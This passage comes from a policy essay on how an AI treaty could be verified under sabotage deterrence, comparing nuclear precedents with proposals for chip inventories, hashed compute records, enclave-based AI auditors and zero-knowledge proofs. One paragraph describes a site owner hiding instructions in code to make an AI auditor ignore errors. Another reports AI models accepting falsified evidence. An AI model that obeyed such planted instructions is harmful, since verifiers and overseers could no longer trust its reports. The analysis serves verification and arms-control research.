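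If a list of AI data centers gave similarly coarse coordinates, a satellite could still find a campus that draws 140 megawatts within the circle. The list would hide a site with 1,000 chips in a city from attackers, but also from treaty inspectors. Coarse coordinates work for India and Pakistan because neither government uses the list to check a limit.

The effect of the promise is uncertain. Mehmood found no confirmed attack on a nuclear site by either country up to 2024, and credits the agreement with letting both spend less on air defenses around these sites. Critics such as the analyst Toby Dalton think that deterrence, rather than the agreement, prevents attacks, and that the exchange is mostly symbolic. Pakistan did not fully trust the promise. In May 1998, just before its nuclear tests, it received reports that India and Israel were planning to attack its nuclear sites, and warned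 India against doing so. India replied that it would honor the agreement, and no attack came.

The wording would also need to change for AI. Mehmood wants a separate ban on cyberattacks against nuclear sites, to make clear that the protection covers this kind of attack. A promise not to damage data centers would be even more open to dispute, because a hacker could ruin a training run without damaging any equipment.

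### The strikes on Iran

Iran's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, so it contains no promise from Israel or the United States. Iran has to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors, who check that none of the material goes to weapons. The IAEA's members had passed resolutions condemning armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter, but the agency could not prevent such attacks.

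On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing for years to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel bombed Iran from June 13 to June 24, and the United States struck three facilities on June 22. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the attacks affected three enrichment plants, four plants that processed uranium or made fuel, and a heavy-water reactor under construction. They did not affect 13 facilities, including several research reactors and the Bushehr power station.

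The attackers seem to have chosen facilities by what they could contribute to a weapon, much as states are meant to distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary services under MAIM. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again from February 28, 2026, the strikes came closer to civilian nuclear power. Satellite pictures showed damage at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. In Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador accuses the United States of resuming its attacks in the summer, three weeks after a memorandum was signed in Islamabad.

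The remaining declared facility is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran told the IAEA in February that the plant had come under attack, but it has not let anyone check.

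#### What the inspectors lost

The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on July 2. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. That month the IAEA Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. Its foreign minister blamed the resolution, though an IAEA report had already found that Iran had done nothing to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

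The February strikes stopped inspections again. The only inspections reported since then were at Bushehr, in early June and again in the autumn. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place inspectors visited in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. Bombing eight facilities thus stopped the agency from inspecting many others that were not hit.

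The loss is clearest in the uranium accounts. Just before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, not far below weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. If enriched further, the whole amount would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. They have been unable to do so for nearly 18 months, and the agency can't give the stockpile's current size, composition or location. The agency and Western governments believe most of the material survived.

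Satellite images have been a poor substitute for on-site inspection. They showed the IAEA that vehicles were regularly going to the entrance of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

Some of the IAEA's ignorance predated the strikes. Iran had kept inspectors out of its workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since February 2021, so the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had. It had also spent years asking about undeclared material. But until the strikes, it could still measure the declared stockpile, which mattered most in a crisis.

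An attack on a declared AI site could have a similar effect. Suppose inspectors knew exactly where a site's 100,000 chips were the day before a strike. The strike destroyed 70,000 of them, and the owner moved the rest before inspectors returned. At the speed assumed in the earlier hypothetical case, the remaining 30,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days.

#### Whether Iran can refuse

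Najafi argues that the attacks have made safe access "materially impossible", and that the law of treaties lets a state suspend an obligation it can't perform. He adds that the IAEA stopped work first. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran can't suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances and that there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away.

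Safety is a reasonable objection to a visit during a bombing campaign, but it does not explain why Iran has withheld documents. On February 18, 2026, the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information at an office in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter the tunnels. Iran's security argument is stronger. Its officials had told the agency earlier that month that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with Iran's "essential security considerations" while threats continued, and the United States and Israel attacked ten days after the IAEA's offer. Iran could have wanted to keep the plant's location secret because it was hiding a bomb program, or only because it expected more bombing.

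Iran's conditions have since varied. In August it wanted a protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, according to Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On November 29 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, said there would be no inspections of its nuclear facilities while the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026). This last demand looks more like bargaining than an attempt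 to protect the sites, because a condemnation would do the attackers little harm and would not make the sites any safer.

#### Whether inspection data helped the attackers

Iran also accuses the agency of spying. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 Eslami said the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had passed information to Iran's enemies. Iran had earlier published documents that it said came from Israel. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that Iranian sources claimed these showed Israel secretly receiving Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA. When Iran released more documents after the June war, Ynet noted that nobody had been able to verify Iran's claims independently.

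Nobody has publicly confirmed that inspection data guided any of the strikes. The attackers did not need a leak to find Natanz or Fordow, because the IAEA had discussed both sites in its reports for years. Knowing which hall held which equipment would have been more useful, but the public evidence does not show where the attackers got those details. Isfahan was bombed the day after a declaration, which looks suspicious, but Israel could hardly have planned a 12-day campaign overnight.

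The evidence is therefore much weaker than in Iraq, where American officials confirmed some of the eavesdropping. The accusations may still discourage other governments from cooperating. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defense institute, warns that the strikes and Iran's criticism could make the agency less effective in other countries. Even without proof that inspectors leaked information, a government deciding whether to declare a site can see that Iran declared its enrichment plants and then lost them in the strikes.

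### The Open Skies Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues take their model of mutual observation from the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which the United States, Russia and more than 30 other countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. A country had to give at least 72 hours' notice of a flight. The host could put its own people on board and check the cameras, which could show objects about 30 centimeters across. Any member could get copies of the pictures. The treaty did not cap any weapons or protect the photographed places from attack.

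In May 2020 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. Most of his complaints were about access, such as Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad. But he also said that Russia appeared to be using pictures from the flights to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with conventional missiles. He did not identify any target in the announcement that Russia had found this way.

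Russia denied breaking the treaty. France, Germany and other European members shared some of the American concerns about access, but regretted the withdrawal and said they would keep flying because the treaty was still useful. The treaty's American defenders pointed out that companies already sold satellite pictures about as sharp as those from the aircraft. Russia had spy satellites too, so ending the flights would not hide a power station from it. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021.

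The American charge is plausible, because a picture of a power station can help a missile planner whatever the reason for the flight. But Russia probably learned little from the flights that it could not have learned from satellites. Open Skies is an awkward model for MAIM, because under MAIM each side would know from the start that the other was choosing targets. Under Open Skies, which was supposed to reassure its members, the suspicion that one of them was doing so counted as a reason to leave.

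| | What a state reveals | Promise not to attack | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Approximate locations | Yes, whatever the site is doing | An exchange every year since 1992 |
| Iran's safeguards | Sites, materials and designs, with inspections | None from the states that attacked | Bombing, and the loss of nearly all access |
| Open Skies | Whatever agreed cameras can see from the air | None | American withdrawal in 2020, Russian in 2021 |
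| MAIM | AI projects, through spying and perhaps inspections | None, though inspections should spare ordinary services | A proposal |

### A promise that lasts as long as compliance

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, because both aim to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. A rival that takes the comparison literally has good reason not to declare its AI sites. One remedy would be conditional immunity, in which a state promises not to attack a declared AI site as long as it keeps to an agreed limit.

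Such a promise could reverse the incentive to hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center is worth $10 billion. The owner thinks a declared site has a 10% chance of suffering an attack and a hidden one only 4%, because the rival may never find it. Declaring then costs the owner an expected

(10% − 4%) × $10 billion = $600 million.

If a promise reduced the danger to a declared site to 2%, declaring would save $200 million instead. The promise has to make declared sites safer than hidden ones, so it should cover only declared sites. The promise between India and Pakistan also covers hidden ones.

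#### What would end the protection

The owner would also have to know what the condition was. Hendrycks and Khoja defend a degree of ambiguity about red lines. They note that American generals have spoken of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly how destructive, and that no rival seems eager to find out. Such ambiguity may well make a rival cautious, but it would leave the owner of a declared site unsure which actions would end the site's immunity. They add that if other communication fails, early escalation can itself signal that a state has crossed a line. The owner would then learn from an attack that the site's protection had lapsed.

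Iran's case also shows the danger of ending protection whenever inspectors can't confirm compliance. In June 2025 the Board found that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted some. The bombing then made verification much harder, so a state that treated the lack of proof as grounds for attack would have had stronger grounds after the bombing than before it. For the same reason, a refusal to admit inspectors would be a weak trigger for ending protection, at least if it followed a threat or an attack.

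A safer trigger would be positive evidence of a violation, such as a training record that fails when inspectors repeat the calculation, or chips missing from a sealed hall. Even then, one failed test should not be enough. Suppose inspectors check 50 declared sites four times a year, with a test that wrongly accuses a compliant site 1% of the time. They will raise about

50 × 4 × 0.01 = 2

false alarms a year. If a site lost its protection only after failing a second, independent test with the same error rate, this would fall to one false alarm in 50 years. The two tests would have to be truly independent, because a faulty meter that fed both could produce the same mistake twice.

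The owner should also be able to regain protection. An AI site has an advantage over a uranium plant because switching off the chips stops training at once, and a power meter can confirm that they are off. Protection could continue during a dispute as long as the chips stayed off and inspectors stayed in the building. Keeping the chips off would not help if the owner had already copied a nearly finished model to another site.

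#### Whether a rival would keep its word

A government would keep the promise only while it had more to lose than to gain by breaking it. If it broke the promise, it might lose access to the other side's declarations, and its own declared sites would become targets. India and Pakistan both face the danger of retaliation against their own sites, as the warning about Mumbai showed. Iran could not threaten the American nuclear industry in the same way. The United States and China could each threaten the other's data centers, so a promise between them would be more credible than any Iran might have obtained.

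A promise not to attack declared sites would be least credible for the sites most likely to be attacked. A government would have little to gain from attacking a site that ran chatbots, and would probably leave it alone with or without a promise. But if it believed that a declared campus was weeks from producing a superintelligence, it would not want to wait for a second test. Even under the MIRI draft treaty, the council would review such an attack only after it had started.

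India and Pakistan avoid arguments about evidence because their promise does not depend on what a site does. If governments made the same promise for every AI site, a state could bid for dominance at a site that was safe from attack, and MAIM's threat would disappear. Governments could instead give unconditional protection only to sites that physically could not do large training runs, such as those Scher and Thiergart would divide into small groups of chips with slow connections between them. An owner would need time to rewire such a site, and inspectors could watch for the work. Campuses built for training would have only the conditional promise, so their owners would still have a reason to keep some chips off the list.

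## Inspections designed to reveal compliance and little else

A state has less reason to leave chips off its list if inspectors learn almost nothing except whether it is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to this kind of inspection with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

### How the INF negotiators narrowed inspections

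Satellites could not verify the INF limits, because the missiles were small and traveled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost free access to any missile-related facility. The Soviet Union refused, partly because inspectors at its factories could have studied missiles that the treaty would still allow. Coe and Vaynman describe how American officials then decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American plants and could have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

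In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked the output of an American plant in Utah.

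Another instrument, a radiation detector, was used to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the detector could tell them apart with little disruption to the missile forces.

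American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations from these narrower inspections, but thought inspectors would still detect enough. The agreement came about partly because the inspections were better designed, and partly because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power.

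The INF instruments worked because a banned missile had a measurable size and neutron pattern. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, since no test of a model's inner workings gives evidence of danger that all experts would accept. This is a serious obstacle to a ban on dangerous models. A cap on training is closer to the INF case because the number of operations can be measured, though not by watching what leaves the building.

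### Managed access under agreed rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure called managed access for visits to sensitive sites. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

In a data center, the owner could cover the cooling controls and cable routes while inspectors counted chips in racks that the inspectors had chosen. The inspectors would have to trust that the covers hid no extra chips, and the owner would have to trust them not to report anything else they saw. The rules would also need to limit how much the owner could keep from inspection. If each of the 12 declared sites in the earlier hypothetical could keep 2% of its chips behind covers, the state would have 18,000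 unexamined chips. Linked together, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 161 days. A power meter on the covered racks would help, because it could show that the racks were switched off without revealing what was in them.

Managed access is available now, and Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready. But a visit lasts a few days, and a training run can take place between visits. Uppsala University (2026) therefore proposes an AI treaty organization that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors to investigate anomalies.

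Permanent inspectors would close the gap between visits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests placing full-time human auditors inside organizations likely to do forbidden research. An auditor who spent a year in a laboratory would be hard to fool, but would also learn its methods, its schedule and the habits of its security guards, even if sensitive items were covered.

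### A third party that reports only compliance

Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security. It would see everything it needed and tell the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. But both states would have to trust the monitor. The state demanding verification must believe that the monitor would report a violation even if the culprit was powerful or friendly. The inspected state must believe that its rival could not plant spies on the monitor's staff, as the United States did in UNSCOM.

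Rivals have seldom used neutral monitors in bilateral agreements. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty did so in 26%, and an outside body did so in 21%. These counts do not show that neutral monitors perform badly. Governments may prefer their own inspectors because they trust nobody else, or because they want the extra information their inspectors pick up.

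An American–Chinese agreement could use a mixed body instead. Daley imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. Its staff would include nationals of both countries, who could watch one another. Mixed staffing would make bias harder to conceal but give each government's intelligence service an obvious way to infiltrate the secretariat.

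An inspection body that could only announce "compliant" or "not compliant" would also struggle to settle a dispute, because the accused state would have no specific findings to respond to and the accuser would have none to show its allies. The parties would need to agree in advance on what the body could disclose after a first failed check and what else it could disclose after a second.

### Fingerprints of the work instead of the work itself

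If inspectors could check records of a data center's work without taking the records away, fewer people would have to keep secrets. Cankaya proposes doing this with hashes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file's contents from the hash.

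Under Cankaya's design, devices attached to the data center's network cables record the traffic to and from the AI chips. The owner keeps the full record, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching records into a sealed computing environment inside the facility. This environment confirms that the records produce the same hashes, repeats the calculations, and issues a result in an agreed format, such as "permitted training". The confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

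Random sampling favors the verifier, because a cheat has to escape detection in every check. If a forbidden run left a million records and the verifier checked one in every 10,000, it would check about 100 records from that run. But so many checks also produce false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so an error rate of one in a million would still produce several mismatches daily. The verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether somebody cheated or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If it treats every mismatch as cheating, the treaty will soon collapse, but if it dismisses them, a cheat can blame a malfunction.

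Cankaya assumes that neither government will trust a chip the other has made. Each would therefore use its own simple devices to repeat the critical calculations, and the two sets of results would have to agree. The owner would also receive a copy of everything the recording devices sent out, to check that nothing else was sent with the hashes. This is better protection than Iraq had against hidden equipment in the UN's relay stations, but guards or cameras would still have to make sure that nobody rewired the devices or carried data past them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that could do the recording, but does not solve the problem of physical monitoring.

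### AI inspectors

To check compliance with some rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of research, an inspector might have to read a laboratory's code and judge what it is for. An AI system could do this instead and report only its conclusion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests screening all the code at high-risk organizations this way, though inspectors would need to know that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

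Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype. An AI auditor is meant to run in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can open the owner's files, but a filter lets it answer the verifier's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers carry at most two bits of information each, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most

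40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

This limit protects large secrets very well but does not protect small ones. GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits, so stealing them this way would require 35 billion sessions. A verifier could extract a 256-bit encryption key in four sessions, and could find which of 1,000 rooms held the backup power controls with ten yes-or-no questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The facts an attacker most wants are often small. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance as well as limit their number, whereas in Rowstron's system the verifier makes them up as it goes along.

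Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 published computer-science papers, treating the code as secret. When given the right paper, the auditor mostly found that the code matched it, and its few unexpected answers seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. When given a wrong paper chosen at random, it always found that the code did not match. It also answered three questions that did not depend on the paper, such as whether the code was of production or prototype quality, and 18 of these 63 answers changed between the two runs. Most were borderline judgments, but those are the ones a state accused of forbidden research would dispute.

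Both sides would have to trust the same AI model and the maker of the same processor. Rowstron only simulated the enclave and sent material from the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because smaller models that could run inside an enclave were less capable. A Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to send its code to Google, or an American one to Alibaba. Cankaya avoids relying on commercial enclaves because governments are unlikely to believe that manufacturers can resist pressure from their home states.

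The owner could also try to deceive the auditor by hiding instructions in the code to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep such instructions out. It relies instead on a signed record of every file the auditor reads, so that an attempt leaves proof. But only the owner can decrypt the full record, and although a company might have to hand it over in a lawsuit, no court could compel a nuclear power to do so. The owner could also show the auditor innocent code and run something else on the chips, so an AI inspector would need to be used with a system like Cankaya's that records what the chips did.

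AI inspectors may miss even crude falsifications. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), a study of computer-network management, gave two AI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, 24 files of evidence that each contained one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 24 files, while a simple program whose rules were written for exactly those defects rejected them all. Stronger models might do better, but a treaty should still leave any check that negotiators can define precisely to fixed rules, and use AI judgment only for the rest.

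### Proofs that need no inspector

A zero-knowledge proof would let a state prove a claim about its secret data without revealing the data. According to Lawfare, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. The two governments would have to trust the mathematics and its implementation instead of each other's inspectors.

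The method is still too slow to prove the most useful claim, that a large training run followed the declared steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that proving every training step separately is impractical for large language models. It instead proves properties of the finished model while hiding the parameters and training data. That could help check a rule about what a model may do, but a cap on training limits how much computation goes into the model.

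Some claims can't have a zero-knowledge proof, even a slow one. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can verify all claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or an expert's opinion, while keeping the underlying secret. In the paper's example, a company says it has a secret molecule that passes a series of tests. The company can invent the results unless the customer orders the tests, but to order them the customer has to submit the molecule's structure, and so has to know it.

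The proof becomes possible if the laboratory signs each result with a digital key that nobody can forge. The company can then prove that it holds a full set of signed passes without revealing the molecule. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and the customer has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

The same division applies to AI treaties. A proof could in principle settle whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, because this can be calculated from authentic records. But deciding whether a research project is a step towards superintelligence takes judgment, so somebody both sides trusted would have to look at the research and sign a verdict. That brings back the third party, with the same risks of bias and spying. A proof about declared work also cannot rule out a hidden data center.

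Even a sound proof can come with revealing details. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for proving that an AI service ran the model it promised, lists everything it still discloses, including when the provider updates a model, an upper bound on the model's size and a public log of outages, which is the kind of record that would interest a military planner.

### Daley's feedback loop and the test of filterability

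Each of these designs is meant to slow the loop that Daley described in August 2026, in which fear of spying narrows access and the remaining doubt leads to demands for more access. These demands come from officials and politicians whose consent the verifying government needs. Daley expects some demands to point out real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

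Power metering shows why negotiators can't simply choose the least intrusive instrument. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper bound on how much secret computation could be hidden behind a declared workload. The bound is very loose when the verifier has little more than a meter. It becomes much tighter as the verifier can check more, including the data the chips processed, which the owner most wants to protect.

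Daley proposes to slow the loop by testing for "filterability", which means that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Inspectors could not pass the test by promising to ignore whatever else they saw. A technical body would have to specify what each instrument could reveal to a particular adversary, measure how much information leaked when the adversary made repeated queries or combined the answers with other sources, and limit how long anyone kept the data. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on.

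To run such a test, a team of analysts could try to guess a secret, such as which of 12 sites did military work. By chance, they would be right 8% of the time. Suppose that satellite pictures and job advertisements raised this to 30%, and a year of treaty reports raised it to 75%. The treaty reports would have added the last 45 points, and the treaty's designers could try coarser or less frequent reports until the difference was small. The test would have to cover a long period because small leaks add up. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that question one another, finds that even accurate transcripts can together disclose a substantial amount.

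Some early evidence suggests that designers can make inspections reveal compliance and little else. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but does not describe the tasks or say how much leakage remained. Daley also cautions that the work does not establish filterability for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state, and calls it conjecture whether AI monitoring could achieve that. No treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from their other sources.

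Rivals could test these systems together before they agreed on any limits. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that might begin unofficially. If a critic claimed that an instrument leaked too much or detected too little, negotiators could check the claim against the test results instead of guessing.

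### What a bare verdict leaves out

If inspectors reported only that every declared run stayed under the cap, treaty verifiers would have most of what they need to know about declared sites. A government that relied on MAIM would also be reassured, since it has less reason to attack a rival that is not training anything dangerous. But it would still need espionage to learn where the cooling lines run, how good the site's security is and whether sabotage would still work.

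Cankaya's design requires a guarded perimeter and continuous records of who enters a data center and which machines they touch. These measures would stop an inspector from smuggling out data, but they might also stop a saboteur from getting in. Under MAIM, governments are supposed to avoid hardening their data centers, so they would have to decide whether to count such measures as verification or fortification.

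No design can hide the location of a very large data center. Baker and colleagues observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the risk of targeting. For the largest sites, negotiators can concentrate on protecting what is inside.

Small sites are different, because their location may be their main protection. A state could give its rival a hash of each entry on its list of small sites, and reveal an address only when inspectors drew that entry at random. It would have to append a long random number to each address before hashing it, or the rival could hash every address in the country and look for matches. If the list had 1,000 entries and 5% of them were false, inspectors who opened 50 would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false entry. The rival's military planners would learn only those 50 addresses. This sampling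 would not reveal a site missing from the list, but if someone found the site by other means, the state would have no entry to produce for it.

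## Whether threats of sabotage can prepare the way for an AI treaty

Inspections that reveal only compliance are of no use until a government agrees to accept them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that threats of sabotage could bring governments to that point. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", and their argument has four steps:

1. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let its rival see its AI projects.
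2. A rival that can see the projects is less likely to attack one by mistake.
3. The inspections and talks that begin this way can later support more precise limits.
4. Those limits will hold only if other states can detect violations and stop them by force.

If the threats frightened nobody, MAIM would fail as deterrence and could not lead to a treaty either. But the threats might hold a rival back while making it less willing to negotiate. MAIM could then work as deterrence for years and still be a poor basis for a treaty.

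### Why a threatened state might open its projects

Governments won't rush to put monitoring equipment in their most valuable data centers without what Hendrycks and Khoja call "a strong cause", but fear of attack could be one. A rival might attack a harmless project after mistaking it for a bid for dominance, so the government running the project would benefit from proving that it is harmless. Even an ambitious government might prefer mutual inspections to a race that both sides treated as a national emergency.

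Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that the threat of sabotage would change a determined state's mind. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, because it loses the program either way. Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 10 to a state, and that sabotage would stop the project 70% of the time. The state would carry on, because doing so is worth 3 on average and giving up is worth nothing.

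Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave developers free to use safer ones. If AI development without a recursion were worth 4 to the state, the state would do better to give up the recursion. The RAND objection is therefore strong against a threat to end a country's whole AI program but weaker against a threat to one method. A treaty would weaken the objection further, because a state that stopped would know that its rival had stopped too.

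A threatened state could also protect its projects instead of opening them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might respond to Chinese threats by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centers, and making it hard for China to judge how far American AI had advanced or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. In a comment under the article, a defender of MAIM conceded that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible, though destabilizing, way to escape the regime.

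Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening is expensive and that a state which persists with it reveals hostile intentions. Hardening is expensive, but it reveals hostile intentions only if peaceful states would not do it, and some analysts want them to. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States hides, disperses, defends and hardens parts of its AI infrastructure so that no surprise attack could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A government that took this advice would look much like one preparing a bid for dominance when seen from outside.

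Some of these precautions would obstruct a treaty more than others. Inspectors can count chips in a hardened building if the owner lets them in. Hidden and scattered chips are the hardest to find. A state that had spent years concealing its computing power, for fear of sabotage or on Mazarr's advice, might have to undo much of that work before it could prove it was keeping to a cap.

The RAND researchers also object that the threats are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the coercive party is the state that seeks total dominance. They expect people to accept this view eventually, much as they accepted nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even if they are right, a government that makes concessions under threat has to defend those concessions at home. Wildeford and Delaney expect some Americans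 to portray negotiating in response to a Chinese threat as weakness and giving in to blackmail.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, suggests that Washington could get around this by saying it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. Delaney also argues that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Threats are therefore more likely to lead to an agreement if the government making them offers to accept the same limits.

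David Abecassis of MIRI adds that information obtained by coercion would need "the utmost scrutiny" before anyone could trust it. This is mainly a problem for a treaty, because deterrence can work even with an incomplete list.

### Whether states would hold back without threats

If states have good reasons of their own to stop, threats of sabotage may add distrust for little benefit. Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. In their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

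*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when self-interest would lead a state to stop racing. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance, based on surveys of AI researchers, of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

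The main result appears in a simplified version with two equally advanced states. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs 5. A state that races against a paused rival always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. One state's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| **State races** | 0.10 | −0.33 |

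Each state should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Both would prefer a mutual pause, but neither wants to be the only one to pause. With these figures, a state should pause if it is at least 52% confident that its rival will.

Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Under other conditions, their model predicts that both states will pause, that both will race, or that the leader will pause while the laggard races to overtake it. They admit that the conditions for a moratorium look limited now, but think those conditions are improving because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and American opinion polls, which are a weak guide to what the Chinese leadership fears.

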